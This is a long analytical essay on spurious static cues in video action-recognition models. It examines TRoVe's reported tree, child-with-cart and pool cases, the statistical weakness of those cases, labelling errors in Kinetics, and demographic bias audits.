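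*Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) goes further in separating movement from setting. Its system, DANCE, derives movement concepts by clustering sequences of human poses and gets object and scene concepts from a language model. An explanation can therefore show whether a prediction came from the body's movement or from the surroundings. In MoTIF, an "action" concept is a phrase that the system may match to a single frame, so a high value for "shoot" doesn't necessarily mean that the system detected any shooting movement. When Knab and colleagues shuffled the segments of each video, MoTIF's accuracy on the UCF101 benchmark fell only from 94.7% to about 94.5%.

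These systems can be used to explain only their own predictions. Studying a separate classifier with a "tree" concept does little to explain why VideoCLIP-XL confuses swinging with climbing. The concept bank also limits the explanation. If a cue is missing from it, the cue's influence will show up under a related concept or not at all. For a team still choosing a classifier, the loss of accuracy can be modest. On UCF101, DANCE reached 87.5%, compared with 88.4% for the same system without the concepts.

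### Separating where from when

*Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) presents a method that works with an existing classifier and needs no vocabulary. For each clip, the method searches for a mask that marks the important areas of the picture and another that marks the important frames. It blurs everything outside the first mask and replaces every frame outside the second with a copy of the nearest frame it keeps. It adjusts both masks to keep as little of the clip as possible without changing the classifier's original answer. The search takes about 12 seconds per clip, or 2 seconds when eight clips run together, so it is practical for a whole validation set.

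If the frame mask keeps only one frame, all the others become copies of it and the clip freezes. A small frame mask therefore suggests that the classifier doesn't need movement. Vasu and colleagues used this to look for suspicious verbs in EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view. They grouped 200 test clips by the predicted verb and ranked the verbs by how few frames the masks kept while the classifier's confidence stayed high. "Wash" came first, with an average of 0.8 of 8 frames kept and about 90% confidence. "Cut" followed with 1.4 frames. The classifier may need only a sink and running water to predict "wash".

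There is some evidence that the frame masks pick out the frames the classifier uses. On the same dataset, removing the frames that the mask had kept changed the predicted verb in 82% of clips, compared with 11% and 12% for two older methods to which Vasu and colleagues had added a frame mask. The picture mask was designed to depend only on the noun, but they found that the verb affects it about as strongly as the noun does.

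The method would probably work less well on Kinetics. Its best results come from classifiers that predict a verb and a noun separately, so each mask can be matched to its own output. A Kinetics classifier has a single output for "climbing tree". For such models, Vasu and colleagues instead push the frame mask towards frames with a lot of movement, which could hide the cases where the classifier ignores movement. On Something-Something V2, where they had to do this, the frames the mask kept preserved the prediction in only 13% of clips for one of the two classifiers.

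The "wash" result is also based on five clips, and Vasu and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. They propose testing it by replacing every frame of a clip with the one that has the strongest visual evidence. If the classifier still predicts "wash" with high confidence, its prediction did not depend on movement. A complementary test would change the path of the hands while keeping the sink and water the same.

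## Swinging read as climbing when trees are in view

The tree case is the main example in *TRoVe*. Varma and colleagues used an object detector to sort the "swinging on something" clips and found that VideoCLIP-XL's accuracy was 16.7 percentage points lower when a tree was visible. The incorrect label was "climbing tree".

The published evidence for this explanation is thin, and some of it fits other explanations equally well, though the explanation may well be right.

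### Sorting the clips with a detector

TRoVe's cluster of tree frames is a poor basis for measuring the effect of trees. TRoVe clusters frames using the same kind of vector that VideoCLIP-XL uses to classify clips. Frames whose vectors resemble those for tree climbing will therefore tend to land in the same cluster, whatever they show, and VideoCLIP-XL will tend to misclassify the clips they come from. So accuracy inside the cluster is low partly because of how the frames were clustered. The cluster will also miss some trees, since a park with trees at the edge might be grouped with the playgrounds.

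The OWLv2 detector used the prompt "tree" and the usual confidence threshold of 0.3 to sort the clips, independently of VideoCLIP-XL. A clip presumably counted as having a tree if any of its eight frames passed the threshold.

Under that rule, a single false detection puts a treeless clip in the wrong group. If the detector registered a tree in 2% of treeless frames, and these errors were independent, about 15% of treeless clips would count as having trees. Such random errors usually shrink the gap between groups, so they are no reason to doubt this one.

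A more serious problem is that the detector finds trees but not their role in the scene. It counts a rope tied to a branch, but also a playground swing with a row of trees far behind it. The clips without trees probably include more gyms and living rooms, so the two groups may also differ in light, camera distance and the kind of swinging. If someone swings out over a lake on a rope and lets go, the model might rank several water actions above swinging, and the error would be wrongly attributed to the trees on the shore.

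Some clips may show both actions, such as a child climbing a tree to reach the rope, and "climbing tree" would be a fair answer for those. Kay and colleagues asked workers who had confirmed an action whether it lasted for the whole clip. If a worker answered "no" for a swinging clip, that would be a good reason to watch the clip before counting the model's answer as an error.

### One wrong label and five places

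The 16.7 points refer to top-5 accuracy, which makes it harder to argue that trees only raise the score of "climbing tree". That would cause new errors only on clips where swinging had ranked fifth.

So either many clips were already close to being misclassified, or trees have some further effect. They might raise the scores of several classes at once. Kinetics-400 also contains "trimming trees", "planting trees" and "picking fruit", which a frame full of leaves could match. Trees might also lower the score for swinging, since a single vector has to represent everything in the clip and foliage may leave the person underrepresented. VideoCLIP-XL computes that vector without access to the class names, because it processes video and text in separate networks. Wang and colleagues list the limited capability of this design among the model's weaknesses and want to explore designs that process the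 two together.

Anyone with the model can easily check this by printing its five highest-scoring classes for each failed swinging clip and counting how many of those classes involve trees. Varma and colleagues don't report that count, or the share of failed clips for which the model ranked "climbing tree" first.

### Confidence on frozen frames

As further evidence, Varma and colleagues turned each frame of the misclassified swinging clips into a frozen clip and recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any class. For frames with trees, this probability averaged 42.8%, which they compare with the 0.25% of a uniform guess.

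Almost any model would pass that comparison. The probabilities of 400 classes add up to 100%, so the highest is always at least 0.25%, and it is far higher whenever one class clearly stands out. Frames without trees are a better comparison, and their average was only about 3 points lower, at roughly 40%. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is small but argue that confidence so far above chance still suggests a learned static bias.

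The result shows that VideoCLIP-XL assigns high probability to one class on these frames when nothing moves. I think it is weak evidence that trees are the reason, because that probability is almost as high without them. The measure also ignores which class received the probability. On a given frame, the class could be "climbing tree", "trapezing" or even "swinging on something". The average probability of "climbing tree" alone, with and without trees in the frame, would have been much more informative.

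Several other things in a still could lead the model to the same answer. People on rope swings, like climbers, often have a tight grip, both hands above the head and both feet off the ground. Kay and colleagues list both classes in a group called "heights", together with "climbing a rope" and "trapezing". The model might also respond to the rope, to daylight, or to a bare branch that the detector scored below 0.3. As the camera follows the swing, a tree can leave the picture while the posture and the rope remain. Some of the treeless frames may therefore come from the same clips as the frames with trees, which would help explain why the two averages are so close.

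### How much of the gap could be chance

Varma and colleagues call the accuracy "significantly lower" when trees are visible, but they report no significance test for this gap and do not state how many clips were in each group, with and without visible trees. The validation set has 50 clips of the class, and they used only part of the set for this analysis.

As an illustration, suppose that all 50 were available, that 25 showed trees, and that the model got 70% of those right and 86.7% of the others. (These accuracies are invented to match the published gap.) The usual approximate 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is

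$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of clips. With the values above, the square root is 0.114 and the margin is 22.4 points. The interval runs from about −6 to +39 points, so the data would be compatible with a huge effect of trees and also with none, or even a slight benefit. The same accuracies with other numbers of clips give the following intervals:

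| Clips on each side | Where they could come from | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | About half of the validation clips | −16 to +49 |
| 25 | All validation clips | −6 to +39 |
| 75 | Validation and test clips | +4 to +30 |
| 241 | All 482 clips of the class | +9 to +24 |

The row with 12 clips may be closest to what happened. Two groups of 12 would give a gap of 16.7 points, or one sixth, if the model got 8 clips right in one and 10 in the other. Other counts would give the same gap, but if the counts were 8 and 10, the groups would differ by only two clips. Six errors scattered at random over the 24 clips would split four to two or more unevenly 64% of the time.

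These intervals also assume that someone chose the comparison in advance. TRoVe instead searched many pairs of clusters and classes for large gaps, and the tree case is one of the few published as examples. Gaps selected this way are, on average, larger than the true gaps, and the detector check cannot correct for that if it reuses the clips from the search.

It is still plausible that trees cause this error, since "climbing" is a label that fits them. But these limitations make 16.7 too poor an estimate of the effect's size to use for comparing models or judging whether a fix worked.

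### The repeat on Kinetics-600

Varma and colleagues also ran the search on Kinetics-600, where the pairing of trees with "swinging on something" ranked first among the cues for VideoCLIP-XL. They take the agreement between the two benchmarks as a sign that the method is reliable.

The two benchmarks share much of their material, though. Carreira and colleagues kept 368 of the 400 original classes unchanged apart from adding examples, and neither swinging nor tree climbing is listed as new or renamed. They report moving a few validation clips from 30 classes to the new test set and some training clips to the new validation set. They don't say how many validation clips the versions have in common, but if only a few moved out, most of the 50 swinging clips are probably the same.

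For a clip that appears in both Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-600, the repeated result is hardly a new observation, because the same model computes the same vector from the same eight frames. If swinging missed the top five among 400 classes, it will almost certainly miss the top five among 600, since extra classes can only lower its rank. (Removing or renaming a few old classes could occasionally raise it.) An unlucky error on Kinetics-400 therefore recurs on Kinetics-600. The repeat does suggest that the search method's finding holds when the clusters and competing classes change, but it adds little evidence about whether trees mislead the model on untested clips.

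Kinetics-600 could be used for a proper replication. It has at least 600 clips per class, while Kinetics-400 had 482 for swinging, so at least 118 must be new. The new clips should also differ somewhat from the old ones because the search queries were wider. If half of the new clips show trees and the gap is again 16.7 points, the interval would run from about +2 to +31, just excluding zero.

There is little evidence so far that trees mislead other models in the same way. TRoVe flagged 33 classes for both ViCLIP models and four classes for all three versions of X-CLIP, but "swinging on something" is in neither group. At least two of these five models therefore had no flagged cue for this class. They may handle these clips better, or they may fail on them with and without trees, which would leave no gap for TRoVe to flag.

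### Clips that would settle the case

Separating the effect of trees from the effects of whatever appears with them requires clips in which the tree, the posture and the action occur in different combinations. More clips of the same kind would only narrow the interval.

The simplest of these tests uses clips of swinging without trees, in which people hang by their hands from gym rings, bars or ropes in a climber's posture. If swinging drops out of the top five here as well, the error does not require trees. Some of the clips should be outdoors, on a beach or in an open field, because comparing gyms with woods would not separate the effect of trees from that of daylight.

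Researchers should compare clips of people swinging from a tree with clips of people on a metal swing set in front of trees. If the model fails equally often on both, trees in the background are enough to mislead it. If it fails only when the person hangs from the tree, the problem is that hanging and climbing look alike in a still frame. Hiding the background would then help little, and the model would have to make better use of movement.

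Clips of people climbing something else among trees might be the most useful test. Kinetics-400 has 662 clips of "climbing ladder", 1,144 of "rock climbing" and 413 of "climbing a rope", and the same detector could pick out those with trees. Someone would have to watch them and remove any in which a ladder leads up into a tree. In the remaining clips, the posture and movement fit "climbing tree" and only the object is wrong. If trees don't make "climbing tree" predictions more common even in these clips, they are unlikely to be the reason swinging is misread as climbing. If they do, the next comparison is with "slacklining", where trees are often in view but nobody is climbing.

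## Pushing a cart read as a baby's action when children and toys are in view

A static cue can be the person performing the action as well as part of the scene, such as trees. For ViCLIP-B, the smaller of the two ViCLIP models, TRoVe paired the class "pushing cart" with a cluster of frames showing children and toy carts. Varma and colleagues then ran the OWLv2 detector on the class's clips with the prompt "child with toy". ViCLIP-B's top-5 accuracy was 23.3 percentage points lower on the clips with a detection, and it misclassified them as "crawling baby" and "crying baby". As with the trees, the figure comes from only part of the class's 50 validation clips, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

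### Checking the answers against the class list

Only one of those two answers is a Kinetics-400 class. Kay and colleagues' published list has "crawling baby", with 1,150 clips, and "crying", with 1,037, but no "crying baby". "Crying baby" is probably a loose name for "crying", a class in which babies are common. The difference would matter if the experiment also used "crying baby", because a zero-shot model would assign clips of babies to that name more readily than to "crying". Anyone who repeats the search should check which name the code uses.

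Babies alone can't explain these errors. Three Kinetics-400 class names contain the word "baby" ("crawling baby", "carrying baby" and "baby waking up"), and "crying" brings the number of classes a baby might trigger to four. But an error under top-5 scoring means that at least five classes outscored "pushing cart", so at least one of them has little to do with babies.

One possible reason is that "pushing cart" itself scores low on these clips, because a plastic toy on wheels doesn't look much like the shopping carts and handcarts that people usually call carts. The toy might lower the score of the right answer while the child raises the scores of wrong ones. The model's raw similarity between each clip and "pushing cart" would help separate the two effects, because it doesn't depend on how well the other classes match.

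The detector's prompt is also broad. A child holding a doll in the seat of a shopping cart counts as a "child with toy", even though a parent is pushing the cart. The child in such a clip is a bystander, so the error is more like the tree case than it first appears.

### Babies sticking their tongues out

The class "sticking tongue out" is a similar case. When the detector found a baby, accuracy on this class was 15.4 points lower for VideoCLIP-XL and 27.9 points lower for ViCLIP-L, the larger ViCLIP model. Both models' wrong answers included "baby waking up", and VideoCLIP-XL's also included "carrying baby". Both labels are Kinetics classes.

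The evidence for "sticking tongue out" is somewhat stronger than for "pushing cart". TRoVe also flagged "sticking tongue out" for ViCLIP-B, so three models have a flagged cue for that class. "Pushing cart" is not among the 33 classes flagged for both ViCLIP models, so TRoVe found no such problem in the larger one. But the models all classify the same clips, and a few baby clips in which the tongue barely shows would lower every model's accuracy.

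Some of the answers scored as wrong may also be true. A baby can stick its tongue out just after waking up, or while someone carries it, and Kinetics would record only one of the actions. "Carrying baby" even fits a clip in which the adult makes the faces. "Crawling baby" is harder to defend for a child who pushes a cart, unless the child crawls to the cart first.

### A cue that stays with the action

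An editor can often crop out a tree or paint over it without altering the person swinging, but neither method works for the child with the cart. Trimming the clip to the seconds when someone pushes the cart leaves the child and the toy in every frame. Removing the background also leaves the child, and often the toy, depending on whether the software treats the toy as part of the person.

*ALBAR* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) calls this foreground bias, meaning that a classifier relies on how the person looks, and notes that earlier remedies mainly addressed the background. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes equipment and clothing in the foreground. Its examples are swimsuits and guitars, which are unreliable cues because people can swim without a swimsuit or hold a guitar without playing it.

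The researchers tested whether such cues affect a classifier on the benchmark HMDB51. They replaced the background of each test video with a striped image, so that only the moving person could reveal the action. Then they cut a person out of a single frame of another video and pasted that still figure into every frame. All the movement still came from the original action, but the pasted figure suggested a different one. An ordinary classifier did about 5% worse with the figure than without it. So did a classifier trained with FAME, a method that puts moving foregrounds on new backgrounds to teach a model to ignore the scene.

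Training against background cues therefore did not protect against the pasted figure. The drop does not measure only foreground bias, though, because a second figure can also cover part of the first or clutter the picture.

Unlike the swing error, the cart error can be recognized from a single frame, which is enough to show that a standing toddler is not crawling. Telling swinging from hanging on a branch requires some movement. A tongue is also visible in a still. ViCLIP-B could have avoided "crawling baby" by giving posture more weight than the kind of person, without recognizing movement any better. Only making a model more sensitive to movement might help here, but it would not address the direct cause.

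### Classes that name the actor

Unlike most class names in Kinetics-400, the names of the three baby classes specify a kind of person. "Pushing cart" and "sticking tongue out" name only an action, which a person of any age can do. A baby doing something other than crawling, waking up or being carried can therefore appear in a video from one of these other classes. Kinetics has no class for an adult crawling or waking up, so treating a baby as evidence for one of the three baby classes rarely lowers a model's accuracy on the benchmark.

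Given the class sizes in Kinetics, it is reasonable for a classifier trained on it to predict a baby class when a small child is in view. The three baby classes have 2,319 clips in total. Suppose a tenth of the 1,150 "pushing cart" clips, or 115, show a small child. Among these four classes, a clip with a small child would then be about twenty times as likely to belong to a baby class as to "pushing cart". To predict "pushing cart" instead, the classifier would need clear evidence of a cart, which a toy might not provide.

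Class names can produce the same preference in a zero-shot model. In the template "a video of a person [label]", the label "pushing cart" gives a nearly grammatical phrase, while "crawling baby" gives "a video of a person crawling baby". The clearest part of that second phrase is probably the word "baby", which matches any frame with a baby in it. A simple test is to rename "crawling baby" to "crawling" and "baby waking up" to "waking up", recompute the text vectors and classify the same clips again. If the model now labels the clips of toddlers with carts "pushing cart", the class names caused much of the error.

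### What the Kinetics team noticed about age

Kay and colleagues looked for effects of this kind in 2017, starting with gender. In 340 of the 400 classes, neither gender dominated, or viewers mostly couldn't tell the person's gender, for example because only hands were visible. The exceptions included "dunking basketball", with mostly men, and "cheerleading", with mostly women. The researchers found little sign that such imbalances harmed their classifiers. All the "playing poker" clips with female players were classified correctly, although men dominate the class. The researchers suggested that the classifier could use objects and movement instead of physical appearance.

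A preliminary look at age and race also turned up little, apart from two exceptions, both about age. In "crying", the classifier misclassified many videos of people other than babies. This reverses the cart case. The name "crying" mentions no age, but babies are so common in the class that the classifier did badly on everyone else. A label can therefore become tied to babies through its clips as well as through its name.

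The other exception was "wrestling". The classifier seemed to recognize adults wrestling in a ring better than children wrestling at home, but Kay and colleagues could not tell whether age or location made the difference. They gave no clip counts or accuracies for either class and called for a more thorough investigation. Comparing children in a ring with adults at home would have been a good start, but with only 488 wrestling clips, those two combinations may be too rare.

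### Children and adults in the same sports

Olalere, Brouwers and colleagues (2021), in *Video-Based Sports Activity Recognition for Children*, examined the same question with more data. They had people look through 5,014 Kinetics videos, and 1,109 (22%) showed a child performing the action. They describe the sample as random, but according to their methods section it covers only 21 sports, chosen because each had enough videos of both children and adults. The 22% is therefore weak evidence about the other classes, and the share in Kinetics as a whole could well be lower.

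They then built one set of clips with children of up to 12 and another with people of 13 and over, covering the same 21 sports. The classifier was a SlowFast network, which processes each video at two frame rates. It had already been trained on another large collection of videos, and Olalere and colleagues retrained only its last layer. They made four versions, using 840 clips of children, 840 of adults, 840 split equally between the two, and all 1,680. The table gives each version's accuracy on clips not used to train it.

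| Training clips | Accuracy on children | Accuracy on adults |
|---|---|---|
| 840 of children | 43.8% | 45.5% |
| 840 of adults | 35.0% | 51.9% |
| 420 of each | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| 840 of each | 46.2% | 52.6% |

The version trained on adults was 16.9 points less accurate on children than on adults. The gap is about half as large when each group is tested with the version trained on its own clips, with accuracy of 43.8% on children and 51.9% on adults. Replacing half of the adult training clips with clips of children raised accuracy on children by 8.8 points and lowered it on adults by only 0.8. The test set has roughly 450 clips of children, so the 8.8-point gain is probably not just luck in the choice of test clips.

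The remaining gap is hard to interpret because of how the clips were collected. To keep the task from being too easy, Olalere and colleagues ran their YouTube downloads through another SlowFast model and discarded scenes it recognised easily. These downloads supplied 483 of the 1,592 clips of children, while all the adult clips came from Kinetics. The children's set is therefore harder partly because of this filtering. Training on the children's clips could also help partly because it exposes the network to more of the kind of YouTube material used in the test.

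The results still don't separate the effect of age from the effect of setting. Olalere and colleagues point out that children play basketball in more varied places and ways than adults, and speculate that the version trained on adults relied on equipment and background colours. Archery fits this idea, because the children's clips looked much like the adult training clips, and that version got 80.0% of the children's clips right but only 62.5% of the adults'. If a child's appearance were the main obstacle, archery should have been hard too. But archery is only one of 21 sports, with perhaps twenty test clips of children.

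Research on facial expressions suggests that the source of the footage also matters. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) tested five expression-recognition models on several datasets of children. Scores usually varied more between datasets than between models on the same dataset. Spontaneous video was especially hard. On one set of such clips, the models scored 30% to 42%, while always answering "happy" would have scored 34%. Each label in that set describes a whole clip, but most of the frames are neutral, and the largest changes in a child's face come from talking. A clip's label could likewise depend on a tongue that appears only briefly, so a fair comparison of babies with adults needs clips from similar sources in which the tongue is equally visible.

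### When the error is also unequal treatment

Lower accuracy on clips of children raises a concern about fairness, but it does not establish that the model treats children unequally. To show unequal treatment, the model's answer must change with the person's age while the action, object and place stay the same, and the change must disadvantage one age group. The 23.3-point difference comes from comparing different clips, which also vary in action, object and place.

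Filing a toddler with a cart under "crawling baby" is a nuisance in a video search, but the same mistake could matter more in a medical tool. Olalere and colleagues mention tools that analyse children's movements to help diagnose motor disorders. If such a tool recorded a child who walks behind a push-along toy as crawling, it would get a developmental milestone wrong, and the error would affect only young children.

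Clips that differ only in the person are almost impossible to film, because nobody repeats a movement exactly. Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026) rendered such clips on a computer in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*. They applied recorded human movements to realistic 3D bodies and rendered each movement with seven skin textures. With 20 actions, 10 movements per action, two camera distances and three backgrounds, this made 8,400 clips. They varied skin tone, not age, but the design would also work for age.

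Băltărețu and colleagues first checked whether five models trained on Kinetics-400 could recognise the actions in the artificial clips. X3D and Slow performed close to chance, so they continued the audit with MViT, SlowFast and TC-CLIP. Models recognised jogging and cartwheels about equally well on every background, but their recognition of golf and celebrating depended heavily on the background, and several models predicted "golf" for any action set in an autumn park. To compare skin tones, the researchers therefore used the camera distance and background that worked best for each action.

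Their main measure is the divergence rate, the share of movements for which a model's answer changes when only the skin tone does. For two skin tones *s*₁ and *s*₂ and *N* movements, it is

$$D(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,s_1} \neq \hat{y}_i^{\,s_2}\right]$$

where *ŷ* is the predicted action and the bracketed term counts as 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. A model that ignores skin tone would score 0 for every pair.

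All three models changed some of their answers. In one example, a model labelled a lighter-skinned figure "cartwheeling" and a darker-skinned figure making the same movement "capoeira", an Afro-Brazilian martial art. TC-CLIP was the most accurate of the three on the artificial clips, but it also changed its answers most often for every pair of skin tones.

Băltărețu and colleagues then tested whether any pair of skin tones caused significantly more changes than the others. Several did at first, but seven skin tones form 21 pairs, and about one in twenty comparisons will look significant by chance. After a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, almost none remained significant. The researchers suggest that the models may respond to appearance in general without a bias between particular groups, or that the clips were not realistic enough to reveal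 such a bias.

A third explanation is that the measure is incomplete. The divergence rate counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong, so it cannot show which group gets worse answers. Accuracy for each skin tone would show that. The comparison between pairs would also miss a model that reacts strongly to every change of skin tone, because no pair would stand out. Finally, the audit has no baseline for harmless changes. If a new shirt colour altered as many answers as a new skin tone, the capoeira example would point to a generally unstable model rather than a racial association.

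Equal accuracy across groups can also mislead. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) compared four models that accept video, sound and text, and found that their action-recognition accuracy varied little with people's age, gender or skin tone. But the models answered "standing" for 66% to 88% of the clips. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer will be about equally accurate for groups with similar proportions of people standing, even if it would treat those groups differently in a harder task.

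An age version of the synthetic audit could apply one cart-pushing movement to an adult's body and a toddler's, each with a shopping cart and a toy cart in the same room. If switching to the toddler's body changed the model's answer to "crawling baby" with both carts, age would be enough to cause the error. If the answer changed only with the toy cart, the model would mainly have trouble recognising toy carts, and children would be affected because they are the ones who push them. However, the rendered toddler would walk like an adult, and the carts would have to shrink to fit its hands. Real clips of children pushing the small shopping carts some supermarkets provide would help check both points.

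## Somersaulting read as diving beside a pool

The model's answer may be right in the pool case, whereas in the tree and cart cases it looks wrong and the open question is why the model gave it. For ViCLIP-L, TRoVe paired the class "somersaulting" with a cluster of frames showing divers and swimming pools. Varma and colleagues ran their object detector with the prompt "pool" and found that the model's accuracy on somersaulting clips was 13.5 percentage points lower when a pool was visible. Its frequent wrong answers were "springboard diving" and "jumping into pool".

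Varma and colleagues call these answers "not necessarily incorrect". They don't say why, but the reason is probably that divers often somersault on the way down. One clip can therefore show a somersault, a springboard dive and a jump into a pool, but the benchmark accepts only one of these labels. To the extent that this happened, the 13.5 points reflect incomplete labels rather than mistakes caused by the pool.

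### How a dive ends up under "somersaulting"

Kinetics labels come from title searches, so a dive uploaded as "double somersault off the high board" becomes a candidate for the "somersaulting" class. The workers who check the clip will correctly confirm that it shows a somersault.

The Kinetics team tried to keep similar classes apart. Carreira, Noland and colleagues (2019), in *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset*, describe how the team used to look through the animated thumbnails of each class, keeping in mind other classes that a classifier might confuse with it. For example, a class named "jumping into pool" could contain people diving or just jumping, so if there was a competing diving class, the team tried to remove the dives. Kinetics-400 has two such classes, "springboard diving" and "diving cliff".

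Kay and colleagues mention no similar check between diving and somersaulting. The overlap would have been easy to miss, because they group somersaulting under gymnastics, with cartwheeling and vaulting, and put both pool classes under heights and under movement in water. The pair is also absent from their list of the twelve most frequent confusions.

Removing the dives made the label "jumping into pool" narrower than its ordinary meaning. Many people would accept the phrase for a head-first dive, but under the team's convention such a clip belongs in a different class. A classifier trained on Kinetics can learn this convention from the clips. ViCLIP-L worked zero-shot and was given only the label's wording, so it is fairer to judge its answers by what the words ordinarily mean.

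Kinetics-700 probably has more overlap of this kind. Carreira and colleagues gave the final clean-up to crowd workers, who saw 16 thumbnails at a time. The baseline network's top-1 test accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 71.7% on Kinetics-600, and the team suggests the workers may not have tried as hard to keep each class uniform.

### Sorting the failed clips

Someone who wants to know how much of a reported gap is the model's fault has to watch the clips. The following procedure takes a few minutes per clip:

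1. Watch the whole clip without seeing its label or the model's answer.
2. Write down every Kinetics class that is true of it.
3. Reveal the label and the model's first answer, and decide whether the model was wrong, the label was wrong or incomplete, or the classes overlap.
4. Recompute the accuracy gap, counting a failure as an error only if the model was wrong.

The answers should be hidden from viewers because "springboard diving" sounds reasonable for almost any clip with a board in it, and a viewer who has just read those words will tend to accept them. Viewers also need a shortlist, because nobody can keep 400 class names in mind. For the pool case, the shortlist can come from the gymnastics, heights and water groups of Kay and colleagues, which contain 27 different classes. Viewers should be free to add others, such as "faceplanting", because the groups are not exhaustive.

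The model is wrong if its top prediction is not among the classes the viewer wrote down. For example, it would be wrong if it predicted "springboard diving" for a child turning a somersault on the grass beside a pool.

If the clip shows a somersault dive, the label "somersaulting" and the model's answer "springboard diving" are both true. The label describes the rotation, and the model's answer describes where the diver took off and landed. Either can occur without the other, so the label is incomplete and the clip needs both. If the diver enters the water without rotating, the label is wrong.

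Two classes overlap if nearly every clip of one could also be given the other's label. A "hockey stop" is a way of braking on ice skates, so almost every clip of one also shows "ice skating", and the two-stream network of 2017 confused the two classes at a rate of 36%. Relabelling single clips won't fix this, so the benchmark's users have to merge the classes or accept either answer. "Triple jump" and "long jump" also have a high confusion rate (26%), but they are different events, so a model that mixes them up is wrong.

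The overlap between skating classes may explain another of TRoVe's results. Varma and colleagues list the 33 classes that TRoVe flagged for both ViCLIP models, sorted by average TRoVe score, and "hockey stop" comes first. It would be worth checking how often the models labelled the "hockey stop" clips "ice skating" or "playing ice hockey" before looking for a misleading cue in them.

When the model gets a clip wrong, it is useful to watch the clip again using only the eight frames the model received. A dive from a three-metre board lasts about a second and a half, so one or two frames will show the diver in the air, and the rest will show the board, the water and people waiting. If a person can't find the somersault in those frames either, the sampling is at fault and more frames might fix it.

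### The gap before and after sorting

Varma and colleagues do not report how many clips the 13.5 points are based on, so the counts in this example are invented. Suppose there are 240 somersaulting clips, 40 with a pool and 200 without, and viewers have sorted all the failures.

| Invented counts | Pool visible | No pool |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 40 | 200 |
| Correct by the original label | 28 | 167 |
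| Failed: model wrong | 7 | 27 |
| Failed: label wrong or incomplete | 4 | 2 |
| Failed: classes overlap | 1 | 4 |
| Accuracy by the original label | 70.0% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy if only "model wrong" counts as an error | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The gap shrinks from 13.5 points to 4.0. Leaving the disputed clips out, instead of counting them as correct, gives 28 of 35 (80.0%) against 167 of 194 (86.1%), a gap of 6.1 points. Neither choice is clearly better, so a careful report would give both. With so few pool clips, the 4.0-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the data would no longer provide much evidence about whether pools lower accuracy.

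The clips the model got right need checking too. Suppose 3 of the 28 correctly classified pool clips show a dive without a somersault. The model got credit for a false label on those, and dropping them leaves 25 of 32 correct (78.1%), which widens the gap from 6.1 to 8.0 points. Reviewing only the failures can remove errors but not add any, so it will make the model look better than it is.

Even a correct answer doesn't prove that the model recognised a dive. ViCLIP-L may output "springboard diving" whenever a clip shows a pool and a board, and be right because most people on springboards dive. Varma and colleagues report that the model remained highly confident on frozen frames with pools. But most people would say "diving" if they saw a still of a person upside down above the water, so high confidence without movement is no sign of a fault here. Clips of someone walking out along the board,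 hesitating and climbing back down would be a better test.

### What top-5 scoring repairs

Top-5 accuracy, which Kay and colleagues recommended for clips like these, forgives ViCLIP-L for ranking both pool classes above "somersaulting", as it should.

This works as long as the setting suggests only a few other classes, but a pool suggests many. "Springboard diving", "jumping into pool" and the three swimming classes (backstroke, breast stroke and butterfly) are enough to fill all five places, and "water sliding", "cleaning pool" and "diving cliff" could also take some of them. The model can therefore give a true first answer and still fail because it ranked three swimming strokes above "somersaulting". It can also pass with four false answers if "somersaulting" is fifth.

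The score also depends on classes unrelated to the clip. Kinetics-700 added "splashing water", "helmet diving" and "swimming with dolphins", and any of these could push "somersaulting" from fifth to sixth place even if the model and the video stayed the same.

A fairer score would count the model's top prediction as correct if it matches any class that viewers judged true of the clip. This requires a complete set of labels for each clip, which Kinetics-400 does not have.

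### Published error rates

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for the action labels in Kinetics. *Noise-Tolerant Learning for Audio-Visual Action Recognition* (2022) relabelled the Kinetics validation videos, but only to mark whether the sound matched the picture, not whether the action label was correct. *NoisyActions2M* (2021) describes HVU, a dataset with several labels per video that takes some of its material from Kinetics-600. HVU's labels could suggest second labels for particular clips, but they don't measure how many Kinetics labels are wrong.

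Part of the difficulty is that people disagree more about actions than about objects. According to *An Action Is Worth Multiple Words*, annotators typically do not agree on what counts as a given action. Automatic detection of mislabelled videos cannot yet replace watching them. *Loss Knows Best* (2026) looks for mislabelled video samples by tracking the model's loss on them during training, and describes the task as an open problem. It tests this method on surgical recordings and first-person videos of people following procedures, where the typical labelling mistake is to confuse two similar-looking steps.

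Better figures are available for still images. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used two existing human relabellings of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to examine the images that classifiers get wrong. By the main relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 28% for the images that ResNet-50, a standard network, misclassifies. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group get wrong, 61% of those with a clear verdict have wrong labels.

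The reason is a simple selection effect. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, *f* the share of images that the model fails on, and *c* the share of wrongly labelled images that it fails on, then the share of wrong labels among the failures is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the labels in a class are wrong, and that the model fails on 25% of the class's clips and 80% of the wrongly labelled ones. Then 0.05 × 0.80 / 0.25 = 16% of the failures are labelling errors, about three times the rate in the class. A better model fails on fewer clips, which tends to raise this share.

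ImageNet's percentages don't carry over to Kinetics, where three workers had to confirm each action. But TRoVe also selects for failure, so its list probably contains more labelling errors than a random sample of clips would. The selection effect is strongest where many models fail together. "Sneezing" and "cracking neck", the two classes that TRoVe flagged for all six video models, would therefore be sensible places to check labels. (TRoVe flags classes and not single clips, so the models may have failed on different ones.)

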